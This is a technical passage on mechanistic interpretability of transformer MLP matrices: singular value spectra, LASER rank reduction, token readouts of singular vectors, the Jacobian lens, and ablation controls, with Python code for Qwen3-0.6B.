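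Agreement with the random law is evidence that training changed a matrix little, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the network relies on a given component. In an appendix to their paper, Staats and colleagues describe training two small image classifiers, one of them with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. The ordinary network reached 53.5% accuracy and the frozen one 46%. They then removed singular values making up 80% of the total in those two layers. The ordinary network still scored about 50%, but the frozen one dropped to chance. Its later layers had learned to use the random matrices as they were, so it needed components that training had never changed.

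### When removing small components helps

Two years before the NeurIPS paper, *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) had reported a well-known result that suggested the opposite. It introduced LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), which replaces one matrix of a trained model with its best low-rank approximation, without further training. On CounterFact, a set of factual prompts, LASER raised the accuracy of the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J from 13.1% to 24.0%. The best setting kept 1% of the rank of the MLP input matrix in the last layer, or about 40 of 4,096 components (a table caption in the paper gives 4).

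The researchers chose the matrix, layer and rank separately for each model and task, using a fifth of the data, and reported accuracy on the rest. Their standard search covered 392 combinations for GPT-J. Results varied widely. Llama 2 7B rose from 44.8% to 63.4% on a test of reasoning about what people believe, but only from 35.6% to 37.6% on CounterFact. GPT-J fell from 19.6% to 19.5% on the multi-step question set HotPotQA. Of the 24 best settings, 20 reduced the MLP input matrix. Most of those for GPT-J and all of those for Llama 2 were in later layers, but RoBERTa's were often in early ones.

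To see what LASER had removed, Sharma and colleagues kept only the small components. On questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after LASER, the model now produced either very common words such as "the" and "of" or a wrong answer of the right kind. Most of these questions concerned facts that appear rarely in the training data. The researchers propose that the small components push towards conflicting answers, so the model with the full matrix outputs a common word instead.

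Two of the paper's controls suggest that part of the gain may come from weakening a late MLP layer by any means. Deleting the layer could also beat leaving it intact, and setting the smallest individual weights to zero, without SVD, produced a similar improvement on CounterFact. Deletion did worse than the low-rank version, though, which suggests that the top components hold something useful. *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026) replaced the SVD with a tensor decomposition and got accuracies within 0.4% of LASER's, higher when it changed one MLP matrix and lower when it changed both.

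Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, tested LASER on other models and offered a more specific explanation. Given "Madrid is located in", Pythia-1B assigned a probability of 0.499 to "the" and 0.079 to "Spain". After LASER, the probabilities were 0.027 and 0.300. Chen and colleagues argue that MLP layers tend to learn which word usually follows the last one regardless of earlier context, such as "the" after "in", while attention layers use the context to produce an answer. The unmodified model also answered "Spain" when given the better prompt "Madrid is located in the country of".

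They also built a small example in which the cause is known. A two-layer transformer had to recall the token that followed a trigger word earlier in the text, but half of the time the training data gave a fixed noise token instead. The trained model predicted the noise token about half of the time, matching the training data. With the second MLP layer removed, it gave the correct token with a probability of about 0.98, so the MLP had stored the tendency to predict noise, while attention had learned to recall the correct token.

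Chen and colleagues proved a result about singular values for models without MLP layers. In the simplest version, a single matrix maps each of two inputs to its correct answer. During training, a noise token replaces the correct answer a fixed fraction α of the time, with α between 0.2 and 0.4. After long training, the full matrix predicts the noise token with probability α, while its top singular component alone predicts the correct answer almost always. The top component separates the two inputs, and the smaller one makes the noise token more likely for both. This shows how truncation could remove a response shared across inputs while keeping the answer specific to each. But the model is linear and its matrix stands in for an attention matrix, so the result applies to late MLP layers only by analogy.

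Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *Compress to Impress*, replaced LASER's long search with a calculation. If G is the gradient of the loss L with respect to W, then

∂L/∂σᵢ = uᵢᵀ G vᵢ

so one backward pass estimates how the loss would respond to a slight change in each singular value. Using 100 examples to choose the matrices, and cutting each matrix into blocks of rows with their own SVDs, they reported accuracy gains of up to 24.6 points. This is only a partly independent replication, because it again used GPT-J and RoBERTa and shares an author with the original. Anyone who reuses the formula should check the sign. A positive value means that shrinking σᵢ lowers the loss, but the paper's written recipe treats negative values as the reason to prune.

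### How both results can hold

Staats and colleagues removed a tenth of the components from every layer at once and measured how well the model predicted ordinary text. Sharma and colleagues changed one matrix, chosen because changing it helped on a particular task, and measured answers to questions. In ordinary text "the" is often the right next word, so a component that promotes it can improve perplexity and still make factual answers worse. LASER's results are consistent with this, as reducing the rank of an MLP input matrix slightly raised GPT-J's perplexity on its training distribution, from 4.8 to 5.0.

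Staats and colleagues preferred another explanation, that the LASER models had not been fine-tuned for the task before their small components were removed. Chen and colleagues' results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are evidence that this is not the main factor. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after LASER, by the number of worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
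|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 → 66.1 | 72.2 → 74.4 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 82.7 → 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 → 46.1 | 50.0 → 50.7 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 56.0 → 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6 → 73.6 | 74.7 → 75.6 | 78.5 → 77.7 | 79.7 → 77.0 |

LASER affected the plain Llama model and its fine-tuned Instruct version in much the same way. Truncation helped when the prompt contained one or two examples but hurt when it contained four or eight, the usual numbers for this test. A plausible reason is that several examples already show the model what sort of answer to give, so a generic habit does less harm and removing it helps less, while losing the components still does harm. Several of the differences are around one point, so only the overall pattern should be given much weight.

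The size of a singular value is a poor guide to whether its component is worth interpreting. In MLP matrices, components with small singular values can carry common behaviours that are necessary for ordinary prediction. An analysis that labels only the top 20 components will miss them.

### Heavy tails

The comparison with random matrices goes back to Martin and Mahoney, who applied it to trained image-recognition networks. In many trained matrices, the spectrum has a heavy tail rather than a clear upper edge with a few outliers beyond it. The number of singular values above a given size then falls off roughly as a power of that size. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021) later suggested that large outliers are a sign of a well-trained matrix, which would let researchers judge a model's quality without test data.

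The theory behind this is unsettled. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) describes heavy tails as widespread in deep learning, in gradients and loss curves as well as in singular values, but calls most theoretical predictions of model performance ad hoc. The exponent of a heavy tail summarises the whole matrix and does not show what any direction stands for. The shuffle control helps here because heavy-tailed entries can produce a heavy-tailed spectrum by themselves.

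### Training time, model size and optimiser

After 1,000 training updates, the large singular directions of every type of matrix in block 10 of Pythia already overlapped with the directions in which the activations vary. The smallest singular directions of the up- and down-projections gained most of their overlap only late in pretraining. Staats and colleagues speculated that these smallest directions hold more sophisticated concepts, but they didn't test what the directions represent.

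The most relevant measurements on model size are of activations, not of the spectrum of W_down itself. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) trained Llama-style models with MLP layers of different widths and measured how many directions the hidden activations (the inputs to W_down) used. It reported an entropy-based measure, which gives weak directions more weight, and the participation ratio (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ² of the variances λᵢ, which mostly counts strong ones. In the 130-million-parameter model, the entropy measure grew as width to the power 1.07 and the participation ratio as width to the power 0.60, so doubling the width multiplied them by about 2.1 and 1.5 respectively. Wider layers mainly gained directions with little variance.

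The optimiser affects the weights more directly. Most of the models discussed so far were trained with Adam or its variant AdamW. Muon, a newer optimiser, in effect takes the SVD of each proposed update and makes all its singular values equal, so weak directions in the update grow as fast as strong ones. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found, over ten random seeds, that Muon gave the matrices of both gated and ungated MLPs a much flatter spectrum than Adam did from the start of training. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) found the same difference in attention matrices.

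*NuMuon* (2026) describes Muon-trained weights as strongly low-rank, which can be true even if their spectra are flatter than Adam's. The paper measures stable rank as a fraction of the maximum. A single large singular value can lower that fraction however flat the rest of the spectrum is, and even a random matrix has a value well below 1. The paper also found that under AdamW the stable rank of the MLP matrices dropped sharply at the start and then levelled off, while under Muon it stayed high for a few hundred steps before settling.

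The effect of the optimiser depends on the task. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), Muon preserved stable rank in a small language model trained on Shakespeare, while stable rank collapsed under AdamW. In a small image model of matched design, stable rank did not collapse under AdamW, which performed better than Muon. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) applied Muon's equalising step either only to the update's singular values above a threshold or only to those below it. Equalising the large ones did most to keep the weight spectrum flat, because it stopped the top directions from dominating each update.

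These differences affect any analysis that keeps a fixed number of top components. The top twenty components may hold a large share of an Adam-trained matrix but a much smaller share of a Muon-trained one. Near-equal singular values also make individual singular vectors less stable. In the random 4,096 × 11,008 matrix, neighbouring singular values are on average 0.0006 apart, so a tiny change to the weights can mix the corresponding singular vectors.

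## Labelling the singular vectors with words

The singular values rank an MLP matrix's components by strength but don't show what they represent. The usual next step is to turn each residual-side singular vector into a list of words, which takes seconds and needs no input text. In GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, many of the lists have an obvious theme. It is less clear that the themes are due to the SVD, because single neurons and the unembedding matrix also give themed lists.

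### From a direction to a list of tokens

Let u be an output direction of W_out. Multiplying it by the unembedding W_U gives one score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W_U u

The token readout is the list of highest-scoring tokens, usually 10 to 50. Since the sign of u is arbitrary, a second list is needed for −u, which contains the tokens that score lowest for u. A person or a language model then looks for a theme in each list.

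*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) explained what such a score means. If we ignore the later layers and the final normalisation, a layer that adds c u to the residual vector multiplies the probability of a token t by exp(c w_t · u), where w_t is the token's row in W_U and w_t · u is its score. The softmax then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. With c = 2, a token with a score of 0.5 becomes e ≈ 2.7 times as likely relative to a token with a score of 0.

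The score w_t · u depends only on the weights, but c depends on the text and can be negative. The readout therefore shows which tokens a component could promote, but not when or how strongly.

The following lines continue the earlier code for Qwen3-0.6B and fold the final normalisation layer's gain into the unembedding, for the same reason as with the MLP's input matrices.

```python
from transformers import AutoTokenizer
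tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained("Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B")

with torch.no_grad():
    W_U = model.lm_head.weight * model.model.norm.weight
    W_U = W_U - W_U.mean(0)   # shifts all scores equally

def readout(direction, k=20):
    scores = W_U @ direction
    for sign in (1, -1):
        ids = (sign * scores).topk(k).indices
        print([tokenizer.decode([int(t)]) for t in ids])

for i in range(40):
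    readout(writes[i])
```

Since u has length 1, a token's score is the length of its vector w_t times the cosine of the angle between w_t and u, so tokens with unusually long vectors can appear in many unrelated lists. Dividing each score by the length of w_t shows whether a theme depends on these tokens.

Input directions need more care, because the layer detects them and doesn't write them. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the readout from the vectors that neurons write to all of a transformer's weight matrices, including the MLP's input matrix. Their argument starts from the token scores z = W_U x that the current residual vector x would give if the model stopped there. Because the vocabulary is larger than the stream is wide, the pseudo-inverse W_U⁺ normally recovers x from z exactly. The response to an input direction v is then

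v · x = v · (W_U⁺ z) = (W_U⁺ᵀ v) · z

The pseudo-inverse W_U⁺ lets us write the response as a weighted sum of token scores, where the weights are the entries of W_U⁺ᵀ v. In practice, Dar and colleagues used W_U v instead. They found that the few largest entries of W_U⁺ᵀ v represent the whole vector badly, which matters because people can read only a few entries.

The SVD of the unembedding shows how the two versions differ. If W_U = Σ τᵢ aᵢ bᵢᵀ, then

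W_U v = Σ τᵢ (bᵢ · v) aᵢ

W_U⁺ᵀ v = Σ (1/τᵢ) (bᵢ · v) aᵢ

The ordinary readout emphasises directions in which the unembedding is strong, while the exact readout, which uses the pseudo-inverse, emphasises those in which it is weak. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* reports that the first singular value of Gemma-2-2B's unembedding is 410 and the twentieth is 32. If v has equal components along those two directions, the ordinary readout therefore gives the first 13 times the weight of the twentieth, and the exact readout does the reverse. The list of words for an input direction is a convenient summary of what excites the component, but the output layer biases it strongly.

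### Reading single neurons

Before anyone labelled singular vectors this way, Geva and colleagues labelled the columns of W_out, each of which is the vector that one neuron writes. They sampled ten neurons per layer from the 12-layer GPT-2 and from WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students in language processing read the top 30 tokens for each neuron, noted any pattern that covered at least four of them, and classified it. One GPT-2 neuron's list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another's consisted of relative pronouns such as "which" and "whom".

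The researchers gave annotators the same task for the outputs of whole MLP layers and for ten random vectors. They drew the random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones. The table shows the percentage of top tokens that the annotators matched to a pattern.

| Vector | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | 37 | 55.1 |
| Random vector | 16 | 22.7 |
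| Whole-layer output | 46 | 39.4 |
| Whole-layer output, without common words and punctuation | 11.8 | 19.7 |

People find patterns in random lists too, so a count of themed lists means little without a control. Geva and colleagues compared neurons with random vectors, and the gap was wider for patterns of meaning than for patterns overall. In GPT-2, patterns of meaning covered 24.9% of the neurons' tokens but only 4% of the random vectors' tokens. The researchers also suspected that their annotators had missed patterns, because the lists gave no context and some themes require specialist knowledge.

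A layer's output is a weighted sum of many neurons' vectors, and in the whole-layer result, summing them largely destroyed the themes. An output singular vector is also a weighted sum of neurons' vectors, with weights from the hidden-side vector, so there is no general reason why it should be easier to read than a single neuron.

An intervention by Geva and colleagues supports the neurons' labels. They increased the activity of ten neurons in GPT-2, chosen for the words their vectors promote, and reduced the toxicity of the generated text by almost half.

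Dar and colleagues, working mainly with GPT-2 medium, found that a neuron's input and output weight vectors tended to have similar token scores. They also converted the weights of two BERT models, trained from different random seeds, to token scores and found that each layer matched the layer at the same depth in the other model. This resembles the test that Eckart and Young wanted for mental abilities, in which separate decompositions have to agree. However, agreement between layers is a much weaker result than agreement between individual directions.

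### Singular vectors in GPT-2

Later in 2022, researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, applied the readout to the singular vectors of GPT-2's MLP and attention matrices. They had found that most neurons mix unrelated concepts, and they expected the directions on which a matrix acts most strongly to mix them less.

They labelled the first 40 input directions of W_in in each of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers by hand. They counted a direction as interpretable if about 70–80% of the tokens in its list shared a theme, but not if the list had several distinct themes. Labelling the 960 directions took about six hours, or 22 seconds each, whereas Geva and colleagues' annotators needed 8.5 minutes per neuron. The share of interpretable directions rose almost steadily with depth, and most directions in roughly the first five layers had no clear theme.

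The share also depended on rank. The first singular vector was usually uninterpretable, with the most frequent tokens at one end and often the rarest at the other. The share was highest in the middle ranks, then fell again. The researchers' informal impression was that few vectors beyond about the hundredth had any theme.

To cover more directions, they then used GPT-3 to label the first 30 singular directions of W_in and W_out in GPT-2 small, medium and large. They first prompted it to name what a list of tokens had in common, or to answer that there was nothing, and then used a second prompt to check whether the proposed answer was correct. They counted a direction as interpretable only if both steps gave a positive result. By this measure, roughly 40–50% of directions were interpretable in early layers and 80–90% in late ones. W_out in GPT-2 medium was an exception, peaking in the middle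 layers.

About 70–80% of directions counted as interpretable under GPT-3's labels at every rank from 1 to 30, including rank 1, where the researchers had rejected most directions by hand. They called this a major inconsistency and left it unresolved.

The labelling prompt offers a partial explanation. Its first worked example listed fifteen very common tokens, including "the", "and", "a", a comma and a bracket, and gave the answer that most of them were prepositions, though only five are. The example therefore encouraged GPT-3 to give false themes for the sort of list that the first singular vector tends to produce. The prompt doesn't explain why the hand labels fell at higher ranks and the automated ones didn't. GPT-3's general tendency to invent themes, which the researchers noticed and only partly corrected, may have hidden the decline.

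The 80–90% figure is therefore probably too high, and it applies only to late layers of GPT-2. It also isn't comparable with the percentages for neurons, because Geva and colleagues counted tokens and accepted a pattern that covered 4 of 30, while the Conjecture researchers counted directions and required a theme to cover most of the list. A better labeller would make fewer mistakes, but researchers would still have to decide how much of a list must fit a theme.

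### Searching and editing by label

The Conjecture researchers also ran the readout backwards to search a model for a concept. They converted a set of words into a vector in the residual stream and listed the singular vectors whose cosine similarity with it exceeded 0.15. Using words about fire, they found a singular vector of an attention head that they had already labelled "fire". The pseudo-inverse worked better than the plain embedding matrix for converting words to a vector, although Dar and colleagues had found it worse for converting a vector to a short list.

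A label based on top tokens can leave out much of a singular vector. When the query in this search consisted of a singular vector's own top tokens, the resulting vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the original, so it accounted for about a quarter of the original's squared length. A better method of combining the tokens might recover more, but two vectors can share most of their top tokens and still point in quite different directions.

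The researchers then tested whether a label predicts what happens when a component is missing. To remove component i, they subtracted it from the matrix:

W′ = W − σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

In one experiment, the components of a matrix from an attention head in layer 22 of GPT-2 medium were removed one at a time, using a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire". Removing the component labelled "fire" lowered the log-probability of "fire" much more than removing the others did, while removing a component labelled "ice" raised it.

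This supports the labels for that head but provides little evidence about MLP matrices, which are much larger, have far higher rank and have a nonlinear function between them. Even in the attention layers, removing one component rarely changed what the model did overall, which the researchers attributed to similar processing in many layers.

### Controls that test the SVD

As a control, the Conjecture researchers replaced the trained matrix with a random Gaussian one and found no themes. The singular vectors of such a matrix are random directions, so this shows that the unembedding doesn't turn just any direction into a themed list, but not that SVD found the right directions in the trained matrix.

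Themed lists are easy to get from language data. Latent semantic analysis, an old technique for document search, takes the SVD of a table of how often each word occurs in each document. Its singular vectors often have clear themes too, and these reflect only which words occur together. Three further controls would help show what the themes in an MLP matrix reflect.

Labelling mixtures of the same singular vectors tests whether the individual vectors are the model's own units. If they are, the mixtures should be harder to label. If the mixtures are just as easy to label, the theme belongs to the subspace the vectors span, and the individual vectors are arbitrary axes within it. This could well happen where neighbouring singular values are nearly equal.

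The more vectors are mixed, the harder it is to see their themes in the list of top tokens. Suppose each direction has a theme whose tokens score 10 standard deviations above the mean in that direction and near zero in the others. In an equal mixture of four such directions, these tokens still score 5. If the other scores are roughly normal, a score of about 3.7 is enough to put a token in the top 20 of Qwen3's vocabulary of 151,936, so the list would contain tokens from all four themes. In an equal mixture of 32, the theme tokens score 1.8, which is too low for any of the themes to show up in the list.

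Labellers should also label single neurons (the columns of W_out) from the same layer, under the same rules, to compare them with the singular vectors. Neither the 2022 neuron study nor the GPT-2 singular-vector study made this comparison, although the case for SVD depends on it.

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* took the SVD of the unembedding matrix alone and found themed lists of tokens in three fairly recent models. In GPT-OSS-120B, the first direction's list consisted of punctuation and common words such as "the" and "and", much like the first singular vectors of GPT-2's MLP matrices. Other directions gave terms from formal specifications ("VALID", "REQUIRED") or software engineering ("Arguments", "Dependencies"). In Gemma-2-2B, one direction gave French plural adjectives and another gave adverbs of judgement such as "Ironically" and "obviously".

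A singular vector of an MLP matrix that lies near one of these directions will be labelled with words on the same theme. Even a random direction is affected. It lies equally along all of the unembedding's input directions on average, but each of them contributes to the squared scores in proportion to its squared singular value. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first singular value is 5.92 times the second, so the first direction contributes 35 times as much as the second. The code above subtracts the mean because part of such a large first value may come from the average of all the token vectors, which shifts every score equally and has no effect on predictions.

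To hold this influence constant, we can build a control vector by writing u as a sum over the unembedding's input directions, keeping the size of each coefficient, and choosing the signs at random. The control overlaps each direction by the same amount as u, and its token scores have the same spread. If its token list is about as coherent as u's, the theme probably comes from the unembedding. The next lines build this control and the mixtures.

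```python
# 32 equal mixtures of output directions 9 to 40
H = torch.ones(1, 1)
for _ in range(5):
    H = torch.cat([torch.cat([H, H], 1), torch.cat([H, -H], 1)])
mixtures = H @ writes[8:40] / 32**0.5

# same overlap with the unembedding's directions, random signs
B = torch.linalg.eigh(W_U.T @ W_U).eigenvectors
u = writes[20]
signs = torch.randint(0, 2, (len(u),)) * 2.0 - 1
matched = B @ (signs * (B.T @ u))
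```

Labellers should see the real and control lists in random order, without knowing which is which. To catch invented themes, one labeller can name a theme from the odd-numbered tokens in a list, and another can use that name to pick the even-numbered tokens out of a set of decoys.

Automatic scores don't need a labeller, but they measure something slightly different from shared meaning. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* scored each list by the average cosine similarity between the unembedding vectors of its top 20 tokens. The highest score in its table for Qwen2.5-1.5B was 0.64, for a list of Korean characters that share a script but not a meaning. A list of specification terms from GPT-OSS-120B scored only 0.24. Another option is kurtosis, which is high when a few tokens score far from the rest. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva,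 2026) compared neurons already known to encode a single concept with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama 2 7B and 95% in OLMo-7B.

In gated models, a label for a direction of W_down or W_up is also worth keeping only if it still holds after randomly rescaling the neurons.

### Why early layers give poor readouts

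Multiplying an early layer's output direction by the unembedding ignores the later layers. The direction stays in the residual stream, but later layers also take it as input and add outputs that depend on it.

For example, suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, token A's unembedding vector is (1, 0) and token B's is (0, 1). An early layer writes u = (1, 0), so the direct readout gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0. If a later layer adds (−0.8a, a) whenever the first coordinate is a, the early layer's total contribution to the final stream is (0.2, 1), and its main effect is to promote B.

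In general, the effect of a small change at layer ℓ on the final vector is a matrix, the Jacobian. For a single token position, it has the form

J = (I + A_L) ⋯ (I + A_{ℓ+1})

where A_k is the derivative of block k's additions to the stream. The direct readout keeps only the identity I. This does little harm when one or two blocks remain, but the neglected terms multiply as the number of remaining blocks grows. In the example, J has rows (0.2, 0) and (1, 1), and W_U J u gives the correct scores.

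Geva and colleagues, however, found patterns among GPT-2 neurons at every depth. One likely reason is their low threshold. Another is that GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. In early layers, the residual vector is still close to the input token's embedding, so a themed list may show which input words a direction relates to rather than which next words it promotes. Gemma 2 also shares the two matrices, which is why Avrahamy and colleagues chose one of its early layers for their tests. In a model with separate matrices, it makes more sense to compare early input directions with the embedding matrix.

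### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian differs from one prompt to the next. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, averaged it to obtain one matrix per layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average is over 1,000 prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ ≥ t. It therefore includes effects, carried through attention, on words the model might produce later. The Jacobian lens replaces W_U with W_U J_ℓ, and the direct readout is the special case J_ℓ = I.

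Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) used these rows to interpret directions rather than activations on a particular prompt. A direction can be labelled by listing the tokens whose rows have the highest and lowest dot products with it, or by approximating it as a positively weighted sum of a few rows, which avoids listing several near-synonyms. Both methods work for residual-side singular vectors.

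For an output direction, the dot product with a token's lens row estimates the average effect on that token's score. For an input direction, it shows how strongly the component responds when the residual stream contains that row. Gurnee and colleagues passed unit vectors through MLP layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured the length of the output. In the middle layers, lens rows produced outputs up to about ten times as long as random directions typically did, while the vectors written by neurons in the preceding layer produced outputs about as long as random directions did. This makes it plausible that some strong input singular directions in the middle layers resemble the lens rows of words, but the experiment didn't test any singular vectors.

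They also tested whether the lens rows have the expected effect. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped the lens row of the chosen item with that of another item, the new item entered the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials. They then split ordinary activation vectors for concepts into two parts, a sum of 16 lens rows and the remainder. Swapping the first part succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder, even when the two parts were scaled to equal size.

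However, the first part accounted for only about 6–7% of the concept vectors' variance. A list of words from the lens can therefore correctly identify what a direction makes the model output while describing very little of the direction itself. The share of a singular vector's squared length that the chosen rows account for is worth reporting, alongside the same share for random directions. The lens also has no row for a concept that takes several tokens to write.

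The lens helps most in the middle of a model. Its readouts are noisy in roughly the first third, and in the last several layers it agrees closely with the direct readout. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Gurnee and colleagues found the lens useful from 38% to 92% of the model's depth. They also found the direct readout useful in practice, though somewhat less reliable than the lens. According to *U-Space* (2026), a later variant called the R-Lens changes how derivatives pass back through the layers and gives cleaner readouts at earlier depths.

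Computing J_ℓ requires running the model, so the labels no longer come from the weights alone. Labelling just a few singular vectors doesn't require the full matrix, because one can estimate J_ℓ u directly by adding εu at one position for some small number ε, measuring the change in the final vectors, dividing it by ε and averaging over many prompts.

Averaging also hides some effects. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, showed that for a unit direction v, the length of J_ℓ v is a product of three factors:

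‖J_ℓ v‖ = a(v) ρ_τ(v) ρ_c(v)

Here a is the average size of the effect on the final vectors. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across later token positions (ρ_τ) and across contexts (ρ_c). A direction with an average effect of 3 that acts very differently in different contexts (ρ_τ = 0.9, ρ_c = 0.1) gets a lens strength of 0.27, while a direction with an average effect of 0.5 and both factors at 0.9 gets 0.41. An MLP component that promotes a word in some contexts and suppresses it in others can therefore have a large effect each time but almost no readout.

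## Testing by intervention what a singular component does

A token readout lists the words that a component of the output matrix could promote. A single run of the model is enough to calculate how much the component adds to a word's score on a given text. To find out what later layers do with that addition, we have to change the component and run the model again.

### The direct contribution to a logit

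When the neurons have the values h, component i of W_out writes σᵢ (vᵢ · h) uᵢ to the residual stream. If we ignore the later layers and the final normalisation, this adds

σᵢ (vᵢ · h) (uᵢ · w_t)

to the logit of token t, where w_t is the token's row in the unembedding. For example, with σᵢ = 8, vᵢ · h = 0.5 and uᵢ · w_t = 0.3, the component adds 1.2 logits. This multiplies the token's odds by e^1.2 ≈ 3.3, so a token with a probability of 10% would rise to 27%, provided that the other tokens' logits stay the same.

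In practice the component changes the other logits too. If a rival token has uᵢ · w = 0.2, it gains 0.8 logits, and the odds between the two tokens change only by a factor of e^0.4 ≈ 1.5. The difference between the component's contributions to the two logits is therefore the useful quantity for explaining why a model chose one answer over another.

The final normalisation can greatly change the size of a contribution. For example, if RMSNorm divides the final residual vector by 4, the 1.2 logits become 0.3. A common solution is to take the divisor from the run and treat it as a constant, so that the contributions of all components, attention layers, biases and the initial embedding add up exactly to the token's logit. The following lines do this for the Qwen3-0.6B layer from the earlier code.

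```python
text = tokenizer("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", return_tensors="pt")
token = tokenizer(" Paris").input_ids[0]

seen = {}
hooks = [
    layer.mlp.down_proj.register_forward_pre_hook(
        lambda mod, args: seen.update(h=args[0][0, -1])),
    model.model.norm.register_forward_pre_hook(
        lambda mod, args: seen.update(final=args[0][0, -1])),
]
with torch.no_grad():
    logits = model(**text).logits[0, -1]
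    rms = seen["final"].pow(2).mean().sqrt()
    direct = S * (Vh @ seen["h"]) * (writes @ W_U[token]) / rms
for hook in hooks:
    hook.remove()
```

Because the earlier code subtracted the mean from W_U, each entry of `direct` is a contribution relative to the average token.

### Direct and total effects

The formula gives a component's direct effect. Its total effect is the change in the logit when we alter the component and recompute every later layer. The two can differ in size and even in sign.

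Manvi and Tajreen measured how closely the direct readout of an output direction matches the effect of adding that direction to the residual stream in Gemma-2-2B. They took output directions from blocks of columns of each W_down, multiplied each unit direction by two, added it to the residual stream, and averaged the change in the next-token logits over up to eight short texts. They calculated the rank correlation across the vocabulary between these changes and the direct readout of the same direction. The table gives the range of the average correlations for each layer.

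| Layers of Gemma-2-2B | Correlation between steering and direct readout |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 |
| 6–8 | 0.07 to 0.52 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| 13–17 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 |
| 25 (last) | 0.91 |

Layer 25 is the last block, so 0.91 is probably close to the best agreement this test can show. The shortfall presumably comes from the final normalisation and other output steps. In the first six layers, the direct readout was almost useless for predicting what a direction does. Agreement also didn't improve steadily with depth, since layers 13 to 17 did worse than some earlier ones. A direct contribution calculated for a middle layer therefore needs checking by intervention. Manvi and Tajreen's pass mark was far too lenient for this purpose, because it required a correlation of only 0.05 and exempted the first six layers.

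### Designing an ablation

An ablation removes part of a model to see what changes. The simplest version sets a component to zero, as the Conjecture researchers did in GPT-2. This removes any constant part of the component's output along with the part that varies with the text. Suppose σᵢ = 8 and vᵢ · h stays close to 0.5 on all texts. The component then adds about 4uᵢ to the matrix's output for every token, much like a bias, and the later layers were trained with that constant present. Setting the component to zero could do serious damage even though it carries almost no information about the text.

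Mean ablation replaces vᵢ · h with its average over a sample of text, which keeps the component's average contribution in place. If zeroing a component harms the model's performance but mean ablation doesn't, the component mostly acts as a bias. For a task built from pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, researchers can instead replace vᵢ · h on one prompt with its value on the other, which tests whether the component carries information about that detail.

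Another choice is whether to intervene in one layer or several. Since uᵢᵀ W_out = σᵢ vᵢᵀ,

(I − uᵢ uᵢᵀ) W_out = W_out − σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

so preventing a layer from writing along uᵢ is the same as deleting component i of that layer. Other layers may also write along uᵢ, and applying the same projection to their output matrices removes a little from many of their components at once. Deleting the component from one layer tests that component, while applying the projection throughout the model tests the direction.

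Any large enough disturbance will change a model's output, so an ablation needs a control that disturbs the output by the same amount. Removing one random direction usually disturbs it too little. In the five layers of Gemma-2-2B that they tabulate, Manvi and Tajreen found that the top output directions of the whole W_down each carried, on average, 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points more of the output's squared length than a random direction did. A random direction in that model's 2,304-dimensional stream carries about 0.04% on average, so it would take about 35 of them, removed together, to match one singular direction that carries 1.5%.

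A simpler control subtracts σᵢ (vᵢ · h) q, where q is a random unit vector. This changes the stream at every token by the same amount as deleting the component, but in an unrelated direction. The `matched` vector from the previous section is a stricter choice of q because it overlaps the unembedding's directions by the same amounts as uᵢ. Repeating the control with many vectors q shows how much its effect varies.

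```python
def ablate(i, mean=0.0, q=None):
    q = writes[i] if q is None else q
    def hook(mod, args, out):
        amount = S[i] * (args[0] @ Vh[i] - mean)
        return out - amount[..., None] * q
    return layer.mlp.down_proj.register_forward_hook(hook)

handle = ablate(20)    # or ablate(20, q=matched) for the control
with torch.no_grad():
    total = logits[token] - model(**text).logits[0, -1, token]
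handle.remove()
```

This code changes the component at every position in the text, so `total` includes effects that attention carries from earlier tokens. The `direct` value covers only the last position and is relative to the average token. A fair comparison would therefore restrict the hook to the last position and subtract the mean change over all tokens from `total`.

Removing one component often changes little, but this doesn't prove that the component does nothing. Suppose one component in each of three layers raises the right answer by 1.2 logits over its only rival, and nothing else separates the two answers. The model then gives the right answer a probability of 97%. Deleting one component lowers it to 92%, while deleting all three lowers it to 50%. An experiment that only counts correct answers would miss the drop to 92%, so it's better to measure logits.

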